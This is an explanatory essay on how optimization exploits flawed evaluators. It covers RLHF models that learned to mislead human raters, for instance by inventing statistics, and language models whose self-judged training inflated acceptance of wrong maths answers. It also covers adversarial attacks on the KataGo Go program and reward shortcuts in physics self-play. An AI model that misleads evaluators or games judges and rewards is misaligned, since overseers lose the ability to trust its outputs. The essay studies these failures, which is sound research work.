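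After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that were correct barely changed. The table shows the evaluators' overall error rate and how often they approved an incorrect output.

| Task and training reward | All judgments wrong, before and after | Incorrect outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
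| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on stories in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Some incorrect programs were harder to read and still passed every test the evaluators wrote.

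### A dispute over the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the explanation for these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. Under these conditions, the policy could learn only to make its answers sound correct.

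They reran the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the policy showed no sign of exploiting the reward model. When they removed the stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer language model or the reasoning step therefore mattered too.

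Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators and reran only one of the three training set-ups. They found a milder version of the fault in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that the information was limited deliberately, to reflect realistic human evaluation, although the original paper does not mention this.

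The finding that people approved more wrong answers after this training still stands, whatever made the answers more persuasive. But in the corrected experiment, training improved accuracy when the reward model could check an answer against the story. If labelers cannot see what makes an answer right or wrong, their labels may favor persuasive answers even when the labels cover exactly the outputs that the policy now prefers.

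### Too few labels and wrong labels

The earlier calculation with 500 results can be repeated for human labelers. Suppose half of the answers of some kind are correct, but the reward model predicts that 80 percent are. Labelers approve 90 percent of the correct answers and 65 percent of the incorrect ones, about the rate that Wen and colleagues measured for one of their trained story models. They will then approve

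0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.775

of all the answers. With 500 labels, the standard error is again about 0.02, so the labels seem to confirm the reward model's 0.8. With 50,000 labels the standard error is about 0.002, and the estimate is still 0.775. The developer has spent a hundred times as much and is no closer to the true value of 0.5.

If labelers approved only 41 percent of the incorrect answers, as they did before that model was trained, the result would be 0.655, and about half of the reward model's error would be visible. Optimization can therefore make labels less reliable on the outputs for which the developer needs them.

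Unskilled or careless labelers are a separate source of error, and their mistakes need not cancel out either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent responses in two collections of human feedback were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority judgment about harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The choice of labelers can therefore matter more than their number, although this result does not establish which judgments were right.

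A developer can pay to prevent some wrong labels as well as to collect more labels. The stories in Wen and colleagues' study averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one, but the evaluators had three. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. A developer could pay for similarly careful reading of a small sample of high-scoring answers and compare the verdicts with the quick ones. This would reveal mistakes people make in a hurry, but not those that careful readers also make.

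## Errors that self-play left standing in Go

The two copies of a program in self-play can make the same mistake, just as human labelers can. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained opponents, or adversaries, that exposed a large error of this kind in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The more successful adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when it was using 4,096 visits (simulations in its tree search) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

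### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Neighboring stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a ring. It then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties. A competent player would see the danger and defend, but KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which explains the attack for human players, describes KataGo making the small, slack moves that Go programs make when they are far ahead. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most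 of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when the game is already lost.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Its success therefore comes from one flaw in KataGo and not from general strength. People can exploit the same flaw. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo program on a public server without computer help. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

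### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with a method similar to AlphaZero's, but against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The researchers also changed the tree search. In self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's moves with the program's own network. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that KataGo would answer badly. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights.

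An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo and learn little. The adversary therefore started against an early version, moved on to stronger versions as it began to win, and finally faced the strongest one with increasing amounts of search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points, and it won 99.9 percent of its games this way. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained another adversary, which discovered the cyclic attack. Training this second adversary took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

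### Why self-play did not correct the error

No one is entirely sure why the network misjudges rings. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator suggests that the network relies on patterns that hold for ordinary groups. For example, players can usually tell whether an enclosed point protects a group by counting how many of the point's four diagonal neighbors the opponent controls. That test can fail when the group forms a ring. People also get this wrong at first, but they usually learn the exception quickly once someone explains it.

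Self-play gives the network few chances to learn the exception. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about defending Go programs, explains that rings are rare in self-play and that the network doesn't generalize to them well enough from ordinary fights. Rings also differ in their size, their liberties and the strength of the groups inside and outside them, so a few examples cover only a few of the possible fights.

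Even when a ring appears, the game's result may not reveal the error. Suppose a player who attacks a certain kind of ring correctly always captures it and wins, but the network gives the attacker a 1 percent chance of winning. Because of that low estimate, the copy of KataGo on the attacking side rarely tries the capture, and it finds it in only 2 games out of 100. If it loses the other 98, training moves the estimate to 2 percent. That estimate is accurate for games between two copies of KataGo but far too low when the attacker knows how to capture the ring.

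Chess programs can miss errors for a similar reason. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a position that a network rates as good for White although Black is better. Ordinary tree search does not visit the position during self-play, so training cannot correct the estimate. The paper proposes a modified search that seeks out positions the network misjudges.

In Go, nobody can check a value network against perfect play on the full board. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* instead uses small games with known solutions. In tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues compared AlphaZero's value estimate with the true value of every legal position. The program had learned to play optimally, but its value network still rated some winning positions as almost certain losses. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited during training.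 The network also gave different values to positions that differed only by a rotation or reflection of the board, which cannot change who should win.

In one position, the policy chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss, so playing well did not require accurate values everywhere. The researchers reduced the average value error by up to 55 percent across their test games by adding transformed versions of positions where the value network's estimates were inconsistent to the training data, and by sometimes using that network to choose moves during training.

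Starting games from varied positions can also help. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), AlphaZero starts every game from an empty board, while KataGo can also start after some random moves or from altered versions of positions in earlier games. This variety was not enough to teach KataGo about rings.

More targeted practice helped KataGo with a famous Go problem from the early 1700s, in which the opponent could capture a huge group at once but should leave it alone. Wu told Go Magic that programs trained only on normal games were "basically hopeless" at it. Wu then trained KataGo for a week on games that all started from this problem. About halfway through, it began to find moves Wu had not seen in human analyses. Self-play could improve KataGo's judgment of these positions, but only after a person chose to start games there.

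### Three attempts at a defense

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. The first was to train on positions from the attack. KataGo's developers had been doing this since December 2022, starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from such positions and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that made KataGo build a larger, longer ring. This adversary won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits per move.

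Another attack did not involve rings. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently predicting that it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version. The KataGo developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* found that changing the repetition rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never matters, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for search to correct than a misjudged ring.

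In the second defense, the researchers repeated two steps for nine rounds: they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. They mixed these games with ordinary self-play to keep KataGo strong at normal play. Each defender beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. But the ninth adversary won 42 percent of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took 26 percent as much computing power as training the defender.

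All nine adversaries attacked rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. People found these differences subtle and the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the defender had to learn each variant more or less separately.

KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes mainly local patterns on the board, and this might have explained its trouble with large loops. For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. An adapted cyclic adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

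Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself may settle on a wrong way of judging groups and have little reason to explore others. But they do not rule out a more general limitation of deep learning, or that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

### How much more search helps

All these attacks become less effective when the defender searches longer. The table compares four cyclic attacks at two amounts of search, using results from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and the Tseng group's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

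| Defender | Adversary's win rate with less search | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

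The rows involve different adversaries, so they do not show how KataGo's defenses changed over time. The last row comes from a fresh adversary that used less than 5 percent as much computing power as the defender. The ninth adversary from the arms race did much better against the same defender at high search, so the 4 percent figure reflects the limits of that particular attack.

Some of the high-search figures are also uncertain. The result at 10 million visits comes from 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but the adversary clearly won more often than it lost. At that setting, KataGo would need over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Search corrects part of the error but is too slow to be a practical defense on its own.

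### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. According to its training page, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games to its public run by mid-2026, and new networks released in March and April were among its strongest. KataGo has also adopted transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that the new design misreads fewer complicated fights at essentially the same speed.

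In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start in each game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game Shin avoided major fights and won on territory. The cyclic attack wins in a very different way, and it works even when KataGo has the head start.

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many possible combinations of groups and liberties to add examples of each by hand. Neither KataGo's update page nor AI Sensei's announcement gives results for the 2026 networks against newly trained adversaries. Tseng and colleagues' results make it unsafe to assume that a transformer alone would stop such adversaries.

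### KataGo's own search and an outside adversary

A separate optimizer, trained specifically to beat KataGo, found the positions in which KataGo loses to the cyclic attack. KataGo's own search had compared enormous numbers of positions without regularly steering its games into this error. This supports the view that ordinary search is safer than the concern about planners acting as adversaries suggests. Players, including professionals, had also used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before their work.

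That protection depends on the opponent, however. Once the adversary starts to build a ring, KataGo's search repeatedly chooses moves that leave the ring in danger, because the value network rates the resulting positions as winning. The search acts on an error whenever it reaches a position where the error affects its choice, even if it isn't looking for one.

The other reading is that self-play corrects errors only in positions that it reaches, and only if one of the two copies finds the right reply. The results from tic-tac-toe and the old Go problem support this, as does KataGo's learning to resist old attacks but not new variants. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites a related distinction by Zhou and Riis, who argue that programs like AlphaZero can become champions, which beat their opponents, without becoming experts, which also play the right move in positions those opponents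 never bring about.

These readings are compatible because one is about ordinary games and the other is about the worst case. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument still holds for average play, and more search helps even against the attacks.

The comparison with reward models depends on how developers use them. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, so it resembles KataGo's ordinary play. Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model is closer to the adversary's training, because in both, one network changes over many steps to get the best result it can from a fixed one.

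The comparison with a language model trained against a reward model is not exact. The Go adversary started from random weights, which encouraged it to explore strange strategies, while a language model starts from ordinary answers and a KL penalty can keep it near them. The adversary also had to beat a much better player, so it gained little unless it found a mistake, whereas a language model can also raise its score by writing better answers. But a language model needs only a high score, which is a weaker requirement than winning a real game.

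## Self-play with a language model as the judge

In Go, the rules determine who won a self-play game even when both copies of the program evaluate the position incorrectly. A developer can train a language model in a similar loop, where the model answers questions, acts as the judge by scoring its own answers without seeing reference answers, and trains on those scores. This requires no human labels, but there is also no ground truth to check the scores against.

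In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this loop on school mathematics, where an experimenter can know the correct answers and hide them from the model.

### A model that grades its own mathematics

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then judged each answer, giving it a score between 0 and 1, and accepted those that scored 0.5 or more. If it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a training pair. Direct preference optimization then trained the model on these pairs, making the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one without using a separate reward model.

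Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, on 1,319 test questions. Before training, the judge accepted 72 percent of the model's answers, and 21 percent of all answers were correct. After training, it accepted 94 percent on average over three runs, and 20 percent of all answers were correct. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90 percent and accuracy remained flat. The judge was far too lenient from the start, since about 51 of the final 74 percentage points between acceptance and accuracy existed before training. Self-play added the other 23.

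The number of wrong answers hardly changed after training, but the judge accepted more of them. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, even though reward models are known to give long answers higher scores. They were tidily presented but contained arithmetic errors.

A control experiment kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead of the judge's approval. The gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three. When the judge's verdict was the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from preference training itself.

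Unlike self-play in Go, the loop has no opponent to look for the flaw in a wrong answer. (Zhou did not test debate, in which a second model argues against the answer.)

When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, was both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24 percent in all five, so the increases in acceptance were inflation.

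### Other judges accept the same mistakes

If the model had learned only the quirks of its own judge, a different judge would reject its wrong answers. Zhou gave the answers from one of the Qwen3-4B runs to four other models that were not used in the training. The last column shows each judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for wrong ones, in percentage points.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Lead of correct answers, before and after |
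|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original judge | 65%, then 91% | 31, then 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59%, then 83% | 36, then 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57%, then 77% | 38, then 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, then 57% | 27, then 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76%, then 92% | 21, then 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44%, then 55% | 31, then 9 |

The last row shows an ensemble of three model families that accepts an answer only if every member does. It still passed 55 percent of the wrong answers, and averaged 65 percent over three runs. Llama alone passed 57 percent, so adding the other two judges cut the error by less than two points. If the three judges' mistakes had been independent, the ensemble would have passed about 47 percent (0.57 × 0.92 × 0.91).

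Taking the lowest score worked better for Coste and colleagues, whose reward models differed only by chance. The judges here apparently shared a preference. Zhou models this preference as a single signal, how plausible an answer looks, and assumes that each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Majority votes and unanimity rules then also become more likely to accept it. A stricter rule accepts fewer wrong answers, but no such rule can reject those that all the judges find highly plausible. The measured correlations between the judges' verdicts on wrong answers, 0.29 to 0.38, fit this account but are low enough to allow considerable disagreement.

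Using the unanimous ensemble as the training reward did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

### Where the gap can be large

Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

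acceptance = a · t + (1 − a) · f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) · f − a · (1 − t)

The share f cannot exceed 1, and the term after the minus sign cannot be negative, so the gap is at most 1 − a. Before training, Qwen3-4B had a = 0.21, t = 0.96 and f = 0.65, which gives a gap of about 0.51. Training raised f to about 0.9.

This bound must hold when acceptance and accuracy are measured at the same moment, because no judge can accept more than 100 percent of answers. It is therefore not falsifiable in that case, although Zhou says it is. An experiment can instead test how close training brings the gap to its limit. The next table gives the accuracy before training, the limit it implies, and the gap after training.

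| Task and policy | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics without reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| School mathematics without reasoning, Qwen3-8B | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Altered school mathematics with reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

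The results in the first two rows depend on an artificial restriction. The instructions made the policy return a short structured answer and switched off its usual reasoning, which kept accuracy low on problems it could otherwise solve. With reasoning allowed, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was small, so the headline figure of 94 percent acceptance at 20 percent accuracy does not describe how these models normally perform on school mathematics. TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, showed no inflation, and its judge was slightly too strict.

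A poor judge can still produce a small gap. In the third row, the judge accepted 54 percent of wrong answers after training, but the policy gave few wrong answers. The same judge would do more damage on problems that the policy usually fails, which are also where a developer has the most to gain from further training.

Zhou also ran a programming test without the restriction. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, with full reasoning, and then acted as the judge. Hidden unit tests measured whether the programs worked. For a single program, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate of the chosen programs rose only from 27 to 29 percent, so the judge's preferences were almost useless for finding working programs. Best-of-n selection involves no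 training, so the policy had not learned to fool the judge.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. On the same programs, the rate at which a Llama judge accepted its chosen answers was 11 points too low with a strict prompt and 72 points too high with a lenient one.

### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B can solve 93 percent of the GSM8K test problems itself. But as a judge, it accepted most wrong answers, even though its standard prompt told it to solve the problem independently. With a stronger prompt, which told it to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers from the trained policy.

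Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which stayed in view throughout, and to accept only if the two matched. On a sample of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 72 percent to 1.2 percent, or about one answer. Hiding the policy's answer gave almost the same result on all 1,319 questions, with the judge accepting about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of correct ones.

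The proposed explanation is anchoring, in which the answer shown to the judge influences its own calculation. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If it solves 93 percent of the problems, it can accept wrong answers at most 7 percent of the time, and usually less often, because two solvers can make different mistakes. Accepting wrong answers 72 percent of the time is therefore incompatible with independent work, whatever the judge's instructions were.

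Extra computation may explain part of the improvement. In the experiments with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems without seeing the answer could reason for up to 2,048. The main comparison is less open to this objection, since Zhou describes its two judges as differing only in whether they committed to an answer first.

The method also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the inflation did not occur. But accuracy again stayed essentially flat. Even rewarding exact matches had raised accuracy by only three points, so two short rounds were probably too little training to show how much the policy could learn from a good reward.

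All this depends on the judge being able to solve the task. Under the same bound, a judge that solves 30 percent of problems might accept up to 70 percent of wrong answers, and it would also reject many correct ones. In the programming test, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

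The judge and the policy must also make different mistakes. Two copies of one language model may misread a question in the same way, so their answers match and the error goes undetected, much as two copies of KataGo can both misjudge a ring of stones. The judge's high accuracy limits the harm on school mathematics, but it would not on harder tasks. The method also requires that two answers be easy to compare.

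### Training a verifier on its own votes

Many questions have a correct answer that can be worded in several ways, so requiring an exact match would reject some correct responses. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-play method for questions about long documents, in which one language model plays three parts. As questioner, it reads some of the documents and writes a question with a reference answer. As responder, it answers the question from the full set of documents. As verifier, it decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer.

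The verifier makes this decision eight times for each response, and the majority verdict stands. Training then rewards the votes that agreed with the majority, whether or not the majority was correct. If six of the eight votes accept a wrong response, training makes such votes more likely. The verifier may then become more consistent but less accurate, accepting similar responses by eight votes to none.

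Yang and colleagues include two safeguards. The verifier sees a reference answer that the questioner wrote with access to source documents, and a fixed rule checks whether that answer appears word for word in the response. They train the verifier on cases where the majority agrees with this rule and only a limited number where it does not, which should slow any drift. The responder's reward is less protected because it is given if either the rule or the verifier accepts the response. This allows credit for correct paraphrases, but it also means that the rule cannot overturn a mistaken acceptance by the verifier.

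With inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, the method raised the scores of three Qwen2.5 base models by an average of 9 to 14 points across six outside benchmarks. These gains measure the quality of the responses rather than the verifier's accuracy, so they show only that any drift in the verifier was too small to stop the model from improving. The documents also give this loop a partial source of ground truth, which Zhou's loop lacks.

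Self-training on mathematics can also help for a while. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on pseudo-labels, which are answers that the system generates and then treats as correct. By the third round, average scores on mathematics benchmarks had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the larger. Further rounds improved the scores little or lowered them, which Yu, Mou and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the labels.

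Ye and Benton's 2026 experiments followed a similar course, although they trained on a judge's scores and that system did not. Outputs improved for a while even with graders that had learned nothing from the stand-in expert, and then quality began to fall. Training on a judge's scores can therefore improve true quality, at least early on, but it is hard to know when to stop without some outside measure of quality.

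### Judging research proposals

A research proposal can't be checked against a correct answer. A judge could first write its own proposal to compare against, but a different proposal might be just as good or better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models judge such work by comparing their choices with those of experienced AI safety researchers.

A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A researcher's initial preference matched that of others only 53 percent of the time, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen label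 on the remaining 92 pairs 77 percent of the time.

In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and the others ranged down to about 41 percent. A judge that guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100 on that many pairs, so only Fable 5 was distinguishable from guessing, and only narrowly. Baig and colleagues add that so few pairs make it hard to rank the models.

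Some of the errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

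The labels are opinions that the researchers formed quickly, with 150 minutes, including discussion, for each batch of 15 proposals. A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to reach a considered opinion. A low score may therefore partly reflect noise in the labels, though the researchers' judgments were subject to the same noise and they still agreed far more often than the models did.

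A rubric, a written list of criteria, is perhaps the nearest substitute for committing to an answer, since it fixes the standard before the judge compares anything. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone favored the worse answer. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 percent without a rubric and from 64 to 84 percent with one. On the research proposals, however, the models already had the researchers' rubric. Most did better with it than without it, but nearly all still scored close to chance.

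If a developer trained a policy on such a judge, the policy could raise its score by writing proposals that echo the question more closely, whether or not the research was any better.

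## Closed games and open-ended tasks

The rules of Go decide every self-play game, but no rules decide which of two research proposals is better. Part of the contrast comes from Go's closed state space, a term that covers four separate properties:

- Every end state that play can reach has a definite score.
- A computer can work out the next state exactly and cheaply.
- No move can alter the scorer.
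- The rules are the same in training and in use.

Go has all four, but other tasks may have some of them without the rest.

| Task | Definite score | Exact, cheap next state | Scorer out of reach | Same rules in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the checker is sound | Yes |
| Python program | Only for the inputs tested | Usually | Only if developers protect the tests | Partly |
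| Article summary | No | For the text, not for its effect on readers | No, the text can sway its reader | Partly, since readers differ |
| Business plan | Years later, if ever | No | No, the plan can sway its investors | No |

A formal proof, written so that a computer can check each step, comes closest to Go because the checker accepts or rejects it by fixed rules.

A Python program is a less certain case. Each test either passes or fails, but a program can pass five tests and fail on a sixth input. Running it usually gives an exact result within seconds, unless it reads the clock or fetches a web page. Some programs never finish, so developers must set a time limit. Users may also run the program on data very unlike the test inputs.

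A summary lacks even the first property. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) treats a summary's quality as a hidden function with no verifier. A computer can easily add a sentence to the text, but it can't work out exactly what readers will then believe. If the summary leaves out an awkward fact, a reader who hasn't seen the article can't mark it down for the omission.

A business plan is eventually tested in the real world, but its profits may take five years to appear and depend on rivals and luck as well as the plan. By then the market has changed, so the result is an unreliable guide to the next plan. Yu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in scientific discovery, where feedback is rare and late, and the standards for judging the work may become clear only after long experimentation. The research they surveyed on self-play for language models was concentrated in fields where a program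 can check the answers.

A developer can sometimes design a task so that the correct answer is known. *From RLVR to RLSVR* describes a game in which the environment secretly makes one player a spy. Players earn rewards for identifying the spy and for attracting few votes. Since the environment assigned the role, it can check every accusation exactly. But this check covers only the accusations, and it doesn't show whether practice at the game improves a model's summaries.

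### An exact simulator with a poor score

In Go, the score is the goal, because the rules define what counts as a win. For most other tasks, a developer has to choose a score, and may choose a poor one even if the next state can be computed exactly.

*PhysEvolve* (2026) gives an example from self-play on physics problems. A simulator supplied the correct answers, and close answers earned partial credit. When asked to predict what would happen next, the language model earned an average reward of 0.373, although none of its predictions in 100 rounds was exactly right. On two other kinds of problem, it averaged 0.664 and 0.787 with fewer than 7 percent of answers exactly right. It had learned to answer that objects started at rest, or to pick the middle value on a scale.

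Such answers can earn a high reward without any physics. Suppose the true answer is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the reward is 1 minus a tenth of the error. Always answering 5 gives an average error of 2.5 and an average reward of 0.75. Rewarding only exact matches would remove this shortcut. But the model's predictions of what happens next would then have earned nothing, and reinforcement learning can't improve a policy that never earns a reward.

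### Closed does not mean covered

One objection is that Go is too large for closure to matter. It has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and AlphaZero's 21 million games, at roughly 200 moves each, contained about 4 billion positions, or fewer than one in 10^160. The value network has to generalize to all the others, just as a reward model has to generalize to answers no annotator has seen.

The objection is correct about coverage, and KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that generalization can fail badly in a closed game. But a closed game provides a valid label wherever play goes. When search leads a Go program into an unfamiliar position, the program can play on to the end, and the rules determine who won. Wu chose the old Go problem that KataGo practised on, but nobody had to label the winners of those games.

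Summarization has no equivalent of the rule that decides who won a game, so someone has to read the article and judge the summary. This would be true even if the set of possible summaries were finite. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 texts of 100 words, and a developer could write rules for producing all of them and still have no labels for which ones are good summaries.

A network can still learn little from a valid label, as KataGo did from self-play games with rings. The opponent can also change while the rules stay the same, as it did when KataGo went from its training partners to the adversary that beat it.

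### Self-play with and without a filter

Experiments on Go cannot easily show which of the game's properties matters most, because Go has all of them at once. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated two of these properties by having a 4-billion-parameter language model set its own programming exercises.

The model wrote a short Python function and an input as the proposer, then predicted the output as the solver. A filter ran each program twice and admitted the exercise to the training data only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. In other experiments, the researchers switched the filter off and admitted any exercise they could parse.

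They also tested two rewards for the solver. One compared each prediction with the program's true output, and the other measured only agreement among 16 answers to the same exercise. If 12 of the 16 answers are 7, each of those 12 receives a reward of 12/16, whether or not the program prints 7. The proposer received a higher reward for exercises that the solver got wrong, judged by either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

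The researchers then repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives one whole number. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), NEG(x)) with x = 2 and y = −5 always gives −2. The table shows the solver's accuracy on separate test exercises. Before training, accuracy was about 14 percent in Python and 53 percent in the small language.

| Solver's reward | Proposer judged by | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Small language, filter on | Small language, filter off |
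|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| True output | Its own claim | not run | 0.6% | not run | 58% |
| Agreement | True output | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Agreement | Its own claim | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

Every version learned with the filter. Without it, accuracy in Python fell below 1 percent under every reward, including the one based on true outputs. In the small language, only the versions rewarded for agreement collapsed.

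The two rewards failed for different reasons. Under the agreement reward, the easiest way to score well is to give the same answer every time. Without the filter, the Python solver's answers agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, and almost all were wrong. Once all 16 answers match, each earns the maximum, so training cannot increase the reward by changing them.

Under the true-output reward, the exercises themselves became flawed because the proposer began to write programs whose output varies between runs. For example, a program that turns a set of three words into a list may print them in a different order each time. If all six orders are equally likely, even a perfect solver can be right only one time in six, and the reward depends mostly on luck. Such programs can't be written in the small language, which explains why the true-output reward kept working there.

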